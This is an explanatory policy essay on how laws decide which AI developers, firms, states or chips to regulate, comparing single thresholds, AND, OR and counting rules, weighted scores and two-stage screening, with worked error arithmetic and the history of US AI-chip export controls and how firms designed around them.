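# One Threshold or Several Criteria: How Laws Decide Which AI Developers, Firms and States to Regulate

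## What designation is and the forms a test can take

Many laws apply only to some of the actors that do a given thing. In the United States, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve than smaller banks do. In the European Union, an online platform takes on the heaviest duties of the Digital Services Act once it has 45 million monthly users there. Such laws need a test to determine which actors they cover. Designation is the act or rule by which an actor becomes subject to special duties or gains a special status. The actor may be an AI model provider, a firm or a state, and the test may use one number or combine several measures.

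### Why laws cut a continuous risk at a line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the bank and platform rules to explain why governments draw such lines. It reasons that duties should match the risk an actor poses and should not exceed its resources for complying. Drawing lines also helps regulators focus their limited attention. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that regulating too many AI developers would divert officials, whose technical expertise is scarce, from the most worrying systems.

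The usual device is a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. They concede that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts actors into only two groups. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Kolber (2021) calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the facts brings a gradual change in the legal result, and "bumpy" if a small change in the facts sometimes transforms the result and sometimes does nothing. If legislators misplace a line slightly, the results of a smooth law are slightly off, but a bumpy law can give an actor every duty or none.

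Tiers make a threshold less abrupt because duties can rise in steps, but each added threshold has to be kept up to date. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) compares this to American income tax, whose brackets stay meaningful only because the government adjusts them with an elaborate price index. AI has no index of comparable standing.

A cutoff has meaning only in relation to a purpose. Kolber imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and an official who must mark where "tall" begins. The task makes no sense until someone tells the official whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or fit to play professional basketball.

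### The target property and its proxy

The target property is what a law is meant to address. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the developers of the most advanced AI models, comes close to stating its own. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to damage above $1 billion. No instrument can measure this risk directly from a model, so the statute relies on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the target property. Its proxies are the developer's revenue and the model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

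Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, accept proxies in general because the law uses them constantly, but they question how well a particular proxy tracks its target. Some proxies are more indirect than others. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and warns that stacked proxies easily drift from their original purpose. This happens partly because a measure becomes less informative once people start aiming at it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

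*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that testing for danger directly, instead of using proxies, is difficult because someone has to assess whether a model is likely to have dangerous capabilities before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have a long accident record and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that AI has no such record. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that much of the value of regulating now comes from finding out which properties are dangerous, so a test that assumed the answer would defeat that purpose.

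Bommasani and colleagues sort proxies into four kinds: properties of the developer (headcount, revenue), resources used to build the model (compute, money), properties of the model itself (results on tests of skill or risk), and the model's impact (number of users). They would start with the kind that fits the law's aim, then check three practical matters.

One consideration is when the quantity can be known. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it learns test results only afterwards and user numbers only after release. A law can hardly require a company to take care over training data if the company learns a year later that it is designated. They also ask whether experts agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope,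 and many then took no action.

### What the test designates: a model, a company or a state

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have designated models and imposed duties on the developer of any model that met its definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead designate companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that an AI system's power now depends heavily on the software around the model and on the computation it uses while answering, neither of which is counted in training compute.

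Stanford CRFM firmly rejected company-level tests in 2023, arguing that influential models came from start-ups with few employees, while many large firms in other industries did only a little work on AI. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025. It applies to headcount and total revenue, which don't show what a firm does with its people and money. It is much weaker against a test that counts only spending on AI.

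A law can also measure something other than what it designates. SB 53 designates developers, but it measures both the model and the firm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a high-compute model and has revenue above $500 million a year.

States are a third possible unit. They apply tests to one another when they decide who may join an organisation or hold a special position in it. No legislature above them sets the test. The status is often a privilege that candidates want, whereas a company would usually prefer not to be designated.

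### The forms of test

Five hypothetical developers show how the forms of test differ. The cutoffs are 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a capability score of 80 and $0.5 billion in yearly revenue.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Yearly revenue | Cutoffs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 90 | $20bn | all three |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 92 | $5bn | capability, revenue |
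| C | 2 × 10^26 | 60 | $0.1bn | compute |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | 85 | none | capability |
| E | 5 × 10^24 | 40 | $50bn | revenue |

A single threshold designates every actor above one cutoff on one measure. Compute alone designates A and C. Capability alone would designate A, B and D, and revenue alone would designate A, B and E. The choice of measure therefore changes which actors are designated, even when a test uses only one.

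An AND test designates only actors that meet every listed criterion, so compute AND revenue designates only A. An OR test designates actors that meet at least one criterion, so compute OR capability designates A, B, C and D. With all three measures, the AND test still designates only A, while the OR test designates all five developers. A proposal to use several criteria therefore leaves the law's scope open until someone specifies how to combine them.

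The Institute for Law & AI traces how SB 1047 changed over one summer from a test with two alternative criteria to one that required a model to meet two criteria at once. In May 2024 the bill covered a model that either exceeded a compute threshold or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance criterion and required instead that the compute also cost more than $100 million. The first version would have continued to cover powerful models as training became more efficient, while the second would have stopped covering models with high compute as computation became cheaper.

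A counting rule lies between these extremes, designating actors that meet at least a set number of the criteria. A rule requiring any two of the three criteria designates A and B. The general theory comes from research on poverty, which has to decide who is poor given shortfalls in health, schooling, housing and so on. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, show that this requires both a cutoff for each dimension and a second cutoff for how many shortfalls make a person poor. If there are *d* dimensions and the rule requires shortfalls in at least *k* of them, then *k* = 1 is the OR test and *k* = *d* is the AND test. They argue that with many dimensions, the OR test identifies most of the population as poor, while the AND test misses somebody who is healthy but deprived in every other dimension.

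Company law has for decades used tests that count how many criteria a firm meets. Under Article 3 of the EU's 2013 Accounting Directive, a company is small if it stays within at least two of three limits, which the European Commission currently gives as a balance sheet total of €7.5 million, turnover of €15 million and 50 employees. A firm can therefore exceed the turnover limit in an exceptional year and still count as small if it stays within the other two.

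A weighted score multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. Unlike a counting rule, it lets a surplus on one measure make up for a deficit on another. If a test divides each developer's figures by the three cutoffs and adds the results with equal weights, a developer exactly at every cutoff scores 3. With 3 as the cutoff for the sum, the test designates A, B and E. E has the weakest model of the five but the highest score, above 100, nearly all of it from revenue. If the law caps each ratio at 1, E's score drops to 1.55, the lowest of the five, so seemingly technical choices about scale can decide who is designated. Alkire and Foster note that counting avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each figure passes its cutoff.

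Legislators can also attach weights to criteria that an actor either meets or fails. These weights can mislead, as *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* shows for poverty measures. For example, a law might assign 40 points to compute, 35 to capability and 25 to revenue, and designate any actor that scores at least 60. Compute looks the most important, but an actor qualifies by meeting any two of the three criteria, because every pair reaches 60 and no single criterion does. The paper proposes listing the smallest combinations that qualify, which describes the test exactly.

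In an overall assessment, an authority judges a case against listed criteria that have no fixed weights, so the table is not enough to predict the result. It might designate D because anyone can download its model, or decline to because few people do. The most open-ended form has no listed criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

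A presumption is a numerical test that designates an actor unless the actor shows that the test should not apply to it. If the compute threshold were a presumption, C could point to its score of 60 and ask for release. B and D would still not be designated, because a presumption by itself can only remove actors. The EU's AI Act uses a compute presumption but also lets the European Commission designate other models after weighing criteria such as size, test results and number of users. The Institute for Law & AI describes crossing the compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary for designation in the EU.

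All of these cutoffs stay fixed until someone changes them. A relative threshold is set as a distance from the current leader, so it moves as the field advances. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions of frontier AI that work this way, covering models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Suppose the law designates every developer within 10 points of the best capability score. B leads with 92, so A, B and D are designated. If B then releases a model that scores 101, A and D drop out, although their models are as dangerous as before. A relative threshold therefore suits a law about novel risks but works badly for one about a fixed level of harm.

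### Misclassification, gaming, cost and predictability

A false positive is an actor that the test designates even though it lacks the target property, and a false negative is an actor that has the property but is not designated. The Frontier Model Forum says that a compute threshold can produce both errors, by missing small models with harmful capabilities and by overloading evaluators with large models that are benign. Suppose that only developers A, B and D can cause severe harm. A test based on compute alone then wrongly includes C and misses B and D. Adding a revenue criterion with AND removes C but still misses B and D, while adding a capability criterion with OR captures B and D but still includes C. If the test requires any two of the three criteria, its only error is missing D.

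These verdicts depend on the supposition. If C had trained its model on biological data, a general capability score of 60 might be a poor measure of the harm the model could do, and it would be correct to include C. Which error is worse depends on what designation entails. A duty to file a report burdens a harmless firm far less than a licensing regime would.

Gaming means changing what the test measures, without changing the target property, to change one's designation. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it wherever the measurement rules are open to argument, such as whether a developer should count the computation that generated artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that it had to repeat. If C could leave 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of such work out of its total, it would fall below the cutoff without changing its model. The joining rule affects how hard gaming is, since an actor needs to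 be under only one cutoff to leave an AND test but under all of them to leave an OR test. Where designation is a privilege, candidates have an incentive to inflate their figures instead.

Cost and predictability are also grounds for choosing a form of test, along with accuracy and resistance to gaming. Each measure costs something to collect and check, and Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee regulators auditing training practices at great expense with no gain in safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained a broad definition, based on high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, and a temporary one based on compute. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a laboratory could tell from the compute figure whether it was covered, whereas the broad definition required subjective evaluation. Firms that cannot tell whether a law covers them may spend money on duties they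 do not have, or break the law unintentionally.

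## How combining measures changes classification errors

Whether adding a second measure to a threshold reduces classification errors depends on the rule that combines the two measures and on how often both are wrong about the same developer. Proposals to add criteria often rest on the assumption that more information leads to fewer mistakes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), for example, suggests that thresholds based on both compute and test results might improve on existing ones with no offsetting loss.

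In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 10 can cause severe harm. A regulator has two measures, each of which flags 80% of the dangerous developers and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 90. Either measure alone catches 8 dangerous developers and wrongly designates 9 harmless ones. The example also assumes that the errors are independent, so one measure misclassifying a developer does not change the chance that the other will too.

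### AND and OR trade one error for the other

An AND test designates a developer only if both measures flag it. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a dangerous developer and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a harmless one, so on average the test catches 6.4 of the 10 dangerous developers and wrongly designates 0.9 of the 90 harmless ones. An OR test clears a developer only if neither measure flags it. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a dangerous developer and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a harmless one, so on average the test catches 9.6 dangerous developers and wrongly designates 17.1 harmless ones.

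Compared with one measure, the AND test designates 8.1 fewer harmless developers and misses 1.6 more dangerous ones. The OR test designates 8.1 more harmless developers and misses 1.6 fewer dangerous ones. If missing a dangerous developer is more than about five times as bad as designating a harmless one (8.1 ÷ 1.6), OR is the better of the two. Below that ratio, AND is better.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the medical names for the two rules, "believe the negative" for AND and "believe the positive" for OR. Further tests push each rule further in its own direction, as the formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* show. With a third measure of the same quality, the figures become:

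| Rule | Dangerous developers caught (of 10) | Harmless developers designated (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Two measures, AND | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Two measures, OR | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Three measures, AND | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Three measures, OR | 9.9 | 24.4 |
| Any two of three measures | 9.0 | 2.5 |

The counting rule in the last row reduces both errors because it gives the correct result when two of the three measures are right. Under AND or OR, a single wrong measure can change the result.

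All of this assumes that the measures err independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another. If two measures always erred about the same developers, AND and OR would both give the same result as one measure. Partial overlap in their errors reduces the effect of each rule, as described in *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a study of blood tests for a disease of horses.

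Two measures can also make errors on different cases. A PCR test detects the coronavirus early in an infection, while antibodies may take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is often negative. An OR rule works well for these two tests, while an AND rule would miss many people who had been infected. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* reports limits on a combined test's errors, derived by the statistician Pepe, that hold however the two tests' errors are related. For the 100 developers, an AND test always catches at least 6 of the dangerous ones, and an OR test never wrongly designates more than 18.

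### When a score reduces both errors

AND and OR tests don't account for how far each figure is from its cutoff. A developer just below one cutoff fails an AND test even if it is far above the other, and a developer barely above one cutoff passes an OR test even if it is far below the other. A score that combines the measures can use these distances, so it can reduce both false positives and false negatives, even with only two measures.

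Suppose each measure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread among dangerous and harmless developers but a higher average among the dangerous ones. The separation *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A measure that correctly flags 80% of dangerous developers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a separation of about 2.1.

Now add two equally good measures whose correlation within each group is *r*. The distance between the groups' averages doubles to 2*d*. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2*r*, so its standard deviation is √(2(1 + *r*)). Dividing one by the other gives the separation of the score:

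*d* × √(2 / (1 + *r*))

With *r* = 0, the separation grows by a factor of 1.41. A cutoff halfway between the two averages then catches 9.3 dangerous developers and wrongly designates 6.0 harmless ones, both better than the single measure's figures. The next table instead uses cutoffs at which every test wrongly designates 9 harmless developers.

| Correlation within each group | Growth in separation | Dangerous developers caught (of 10) |
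|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.58 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 8.3 |
| 1 (a duplicate) | 1.00 | 8.0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the regulator collects a second figure from 100 developers and catches 0.3 more of the dangerous ones. The medical study *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* likewise found in simulations that the potential gain from combining markers dwindles once their correlation reaches about 0.7.

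The correlation in the formula is the one within each group. Two good measures will also correlate across all 100 developers, because both tend to be higher for the dangerous ones. In the example, measures with independent errors still have an overall correlation of about 0.29. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 people and measured accuracy as the chance that a random sick person scores above a random healthy one. When they held each predictor's average and spread fixed in each group, accuracy rose from 0.770 to 0.795 as the correlation within the groups fell from 0.2 to −0.1. When they instead fixed each predictor's separate effect on risk and varied the correlation across the whole population, accuracy rose with correlation. Regulators therefore cannot tell from a single industry-wide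 correlation whether a second measure is worth having.

### Near-duplicates and independent measures

Several common measures of an AI model are nearly duplicates. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the amount of training data, and the cost of a training run depends largely on its compute. If the errors of these four measures correlated at 0.8, a score that averaged them would separate the groups only 8% better than one of them alone. Adding more measures that were equally correlated could not raise the gain above 12%, whereas averaging one measure with a single independent measure of the same quality would give a gain of 41%.

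Test results also overlap heavily. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component behind the scores and a second that is only borderline significant. These correlations are calculated across all models, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. They suggest, however, that ten general benchmarks listed in a law would mostly measure the same thing. Using all ten would make the estimate of general capability more reliable but add little information about a specific danger.

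Compute and measured capability overlap less, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model trained two years after another could get the same capability score with a thirty-sixth of the compute.

In an example of near-duplicate measures from medicine, 27 additional markers for ovarian cancer together added little to the established marker, CA125, though many predicted the disease well on their own. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, traced this to correlation between markers. In their model, a marker that correlates positively with the main one seldom helps much, while a negatively correlated marker can always help, even if it predicts almost nothing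 alone. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, proved that negative correlation between predictors of the same risk improves prediction when the data are normally distributed.

A figure that is useless alone can also help by correcting another. The amount of compute a developer used in failed training runs is almost no guide to how dangerous its model is, but subtracting it from the developer's total compute would give a better measure of the compute used to train the model. Lawmakers may therefore choose a poor set of criteria if they rank each one separately and keep the best few.

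### Choosing the weights

If a law combines several measures into a score, someone has to set the weights. The statistical method is to choose the weights that would have best predicted the outcomes of past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared this method with expert judgement and with giving every predictor the same weight.

In one of the studies, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated 0.33 on average with the actual grades. Fitted weights achieved 0.57 on new cases, and equal weights achieved 0.60. Equal weights also did better at predicting how the faculty at Oregon would later rate its students, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee. Fitted weights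 did better in a study of psychiatric diagnosis, with 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. That study had 861 patients for 11 predictors, or 78 patients per predictor, whereas the study of grades had 9 students per predictor.

The pattern fits Dawes's rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones. With fewer cases, the fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the sample. Equal weights lose little because moderate departures from the best weights barely change the result, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Even when two predictors are uncorrelated, a score that doubles the weight of one has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that doubles the weight of the other. That figure rises to 0.98 if the predictors correlate at 0.8, so weights matter least when predictors are near-duplicates.

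Later work strengthened the finding by showing that equal weights often predict new cases better than fitted ones, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*. The formula can be as simple as comparing two counts. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of couples who recorded how often they had sex and how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did.

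Equal weights are a reasonable default for legislators who designate AI developers, because they have almost no past catastrophes to fit weights to. Dawes's evidence supports this only in part, because it concerns how well a formula ranks people. When critics objected that it ignored the consequences of misclassification, Dawes replied that most social choices pick the best from a set of candidates. A designation law must instead decide about each developer separately, so it also needs a cutoff, which a good ranking cannot supply.

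Equal weights also make sense only once the measures share a scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out several ways to rescale. One gives the lowest actor 0 on each measure and the highest 1. If the five hypothetical developers' compute and capability figures are rescaled this way and weighted equally, A ranks first, followed by B with 1.19, D with 1.12 and C with 1.05. With the same figures, doubling the weight of compute lifts C to second place with 1.71. If compute keeps its double weight but is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts the same, C drops back to fourth. The procedure is also sensitive to extremes, since a newcomer with ten times A's compute would push everyone else's compute score towards zero.

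The handbook treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements. OECD expert groups advise on the variables and weights of the organisation's own indexes. If two indicators measure the same thing, equal weights count it twice. Yet the handbook warns against deleting indicators just because they correlate. The share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003, but they may describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

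Separating value judgements from facts can make a dispute easier to settle. Dawes describes how Denver's officials and their critics argued over which bullet the police should use. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use. The city council accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and risk of injury, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

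### When one measure hides another

A high figure can offset a low one in a score, which specialists call compensation. This is why the weighted score in the earlier example designated E, which had huge revenue, and missed D, which had none.

Multiplying the measures instead of adding them does not necessarily help. The handbook recommends it when a high figure on one measure should compensate less for a low figure on another, because a very low figure then greatly reduces the whole result. If the law multiplies each developer's three ratios to the cutoffs and designates those whose product exceeds 1, E still qualifies with 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. D now scores zero and would do so however dangerous its model became. Multiplication suits properties that require all the measured factors together, which may not be true of severe harm because one factor may be enough to cause it.

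Separate cutoffs deal with the problem directly. A floor, such as a rule that no developer with a capability score below 50 is designated, excludes E whatever its revenue. An override, such as a rule that a capability score above 80 is enough by itself, brings in D. The floor works like an AND condition, so it risks missing developers that should be regulated. The override works like an OR condition, so it risks including developers that should not be. With both in place, the test designates A, B and D, but so would the capability cutoff of 80 alone. The combined score would be needed only for developers with capability scores between 50 and 80, and a legislator could reasonably ask whether those cases justify the added complexity. Bank regulators, who use combined scores, face the same question.

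### A low cutoff as a first filter

Supporters of a single threshold can accept all of this and still prefer one number, because a regulator who fears missing a dangerous developer can lower the cutoff. In the example, lowering it enough to catch 9.6 of the 10 dangerous developers raises the number of harmless developers wrongly flagged from 9 to about 32 of the 90. If a flag brings the full legal duties, lowering the cutoff is worthwhile only when missing a dangerous developer does more than about 14 times as much harm as wrongly designating a harmless one. If a flag brings only a closer look, each false positive does much less harm.

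Health services already test for HIV this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a first test that finds nearly everyone who may be infected, followed by a more exact test for those with a positive result. Because fewer people need the second test, it can be slow and expensive. If an examination confirms 95% of the dangerous developers sent to it and clears 90% of the harmless ones, again with independent errors, the two stages together catch 9.1 dangerous developers and wrongly designate 3.2 harmless ones. The best two-measure score catches 9.3 and wrongly designates 6.0, so the two stages miss one more in every fifty dangerous developers but produce about half as many false positives.

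Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a measure that officials can check easily and that should trigger further scrutiny. They consider it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, because the two kinds of threshold can serve different purposes.

The low cutoff sends about 42 developers to the second-stage examination. An OR test that catches just as many dangerous developers would send 27, and a score combining two independent measures would send 19. But both alternatives require the second measure from all 100 developers beforehand, so the low cutoff is cheaper if that measure is expensive, as a serious test for dangerous capabilities is likely to be.

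The workload also grows if the cutoff stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. A cutoff of 10^25 would require about twice as many examinations as one of 10^26, and the number of models added each year is rising.

A second-stage examination is most useful when it gathers new facts, such as the results of tests on the model, and least useful when officials only reconsider the figures they already have. This follows from Dawes's finding that experts are good at noticing and recording relevant facts but poor at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the disease's overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did.

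The examination cannot cover a developer below the first cutoff, however good it is. Lowering a compute threshold brings in dangerous models that fall just under it. But a small model trained on biological data might use a thousandth of the compute, and a cutoff low enough to include it would include most of the industry. To cover that developer, the law would need a second criterion joined by OR.

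## How actors stay outside a test, and what it costs them

The error rates in the example of 100 developers assume that nobody reacts to the test. In practice, a developer that wants to avoid designation can compare the burden of the legal duties with the cost of staying outside the test. That cost depends heavily on how the law combines its criteria.

### The cost of escape under each form

Suppose a developer meets two criteria. Getting below the first cutoff would cost it $10 million in lost sales or performance, and getting below the second would cost $2 million. Escaping a single threshold on the first measure would cost $10 million. Under an AND test, the developer only has to fail one criterion, so it can escape by getting below the second cutoff for $2 million. Under an OR test, it has to fail both, which would cost $12 million. If the duties that come with designation would cost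 the developer $5 million, it will avoid designation under the AND test but accept it under the other two.

If adding a criterion changes the cost of escaping a test, the cost falls when the criterion is joined with AND and rises when it is joined with OR. Counting rules, which require a set number of criteria, fall in between. If an actor meets *m* criteria and the rule requires *k*, it has to fail the cheapest *m* − *k* + 1 of them. With a third criterion that costs $5 million to fail, escaping a rule that requires any two of the three costs $7 million. The order reverses for a state that wants the status, so an AND test is the most expensive to enter.

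A developer escapes a weighted-score test by lowering whichever measure costs least per point, so a heavier weight makes a measure a more attractive target. Suppose a developer is 4 points over the cutoff. Giving up a unit of compute costs $10 million and removes 5 points, while giving up a unit of revenue costs $3 million and removes 1. Compute costs $2 million per point and revenue $3 million, so the developer cuts compute and escapes for $8 million. If legislators halve the weight of compute and reset the cutoff so that the developer is still 4 points over, compute costs $4 million per point. The developer then cuts revenue instead and pays $12 million.

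These reactions can reverse the ranking of tests by accuracy. In the earlier example, an AND test caught 6.4 of the 10 dangerous developers, an OR test 9.6 and either measure alone 8. If half of the dangerous developers can easily arrange to fail the second measure, the AND test catches only 3.2. The OR test catches 8.8, because the first measure still works on everyone, and the first measure alone still catches 8.

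The OR test loses some of this advantage when its criteria overlap. A developer that cuts its training compute also cuts the cost of training, so a test that applies above either threshold may be little harder to escape than a test with only one. Escape is harmless if it removes the danger. An AND test would therefore be safe if severe harm required every listed property, because a developer that gave up any of them could no longer cause the harm. Escape becomes a problem when an actor can easily avoid meeting a criterion while keeping the property the law targets.

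### Export controls on AI chips

American controls on chip exports included such a criterion. They designate products instead of developers, but a chip designer faces the same choice. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required licences to export the most advanced chips to China, with a presumption that officials would deny most applications. The rule was meant to keep China from using advanced computing for surveillance and military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons.

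According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the test covered a chip only if it met both of two criteria. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with others, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed was plausibly included because training a large model requires many chips to work together.

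Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips met both criteria. For the Chinese market, the company legally made the A800 and H800, which had the same processing performance but a slower interconnect. SemiAnalysis judged that the new chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Intel later did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export*.

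In the example's terms, Nvidia had found the $2 million criterion. The Chinese market was worth far more than a redesign would cost. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that even in 2026, under a later licensing scheme, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H100's generation to Chinese customers in one quarter. Nvidia then stopped those shipments without publicly explaining why.

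The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips not covered by the first rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. It dropped the interconnect criterion and added performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. The table shows the main test at each stage.

| Rule | Test | How a chip stays outside |
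|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 or more AND interconnect of 600 GB/s or more | Fall below either cutoff |
| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800 or more, OR performance of 1,600 or more AND density of 5.92 or more | Fall below 4,800 in performance, and also below either 1,600 in performance or 5.92 in density |
| January 2026 (presumed denial for China) | Performance of 21,000 or more OR memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | Fall below both cutoffs and meet further conditions |

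From 2023, a chip could stay outside the main test only if its performance was below 4,800. Avoiding the test therefore meant giving up some of the performance that customers pay for and the government fears. Officials said the density criterion would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But those chips had kept their performance, so removing the interconnect criterion was enough to capture them.

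Density addressed a different problem: a buyer could replace one powerful chip with several weaker ones. Three chips with a performance of 1,600 each add up to 4,800. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that simply lowering the performance cutoff to 1,600 would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from these older ones. The 2023 rule also put lighter controls on a second tier of less dense chips.

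Dropping the interconnect criterion created false positives, because some gaming chips also exceed 4,800. The Bureau therefore added a criterion for whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. A company can change its marketing cheaply, but CSET notes that officials also look at a chip's features. Other chips are exempt only up to 4,800 and face the lighter controls above it, which limits the damage if companies change their marketing to avoid the criterion, because only weaker chips can be exempted.

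The 2023 categories still determine which chips need a licence in 2026, but the policy for granting licences has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip is below both cutoffs in the table's last row, as Nvidia's H200 is. Chips that exceed either cutoff still face a presumption of denial. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared in January, so a company cannot design a new one to fit under the cutoffs. An independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers.

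A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to deal with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so dividing the chips among them does not avoid the cutoff.

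### Scores that people manipulate

Computer scientists study these reactions under the name strategic classification. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) sets out the standard model, which follows 2016 work by Hardt and colleagues. The decision maker chooses a rule first. Each actor then changes its figures from *x* to *x′* if it values the better result more than the cost of the change, *c*(*x*, *x′*). The decision maker anticipates this and looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has reacted.

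The simplest remedy is to lower the cutoff. Suppose every developer near a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP would find it worthwhile to reduce its counted compute by up to 20%. Developers with as much as 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP could then avoid regulation. If the law sets the cutoff at 8 × 10^25 instead, only those that started below 10^26 can get under it, as legislators intended. But developers between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 have to reduce their counted compute to avoid duties that legislators never meant for them.

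*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation causes no error when it gets an actor the result it should have had anyway. A harmless developer that cuts its compute to fall outside a test corrects a false positive.

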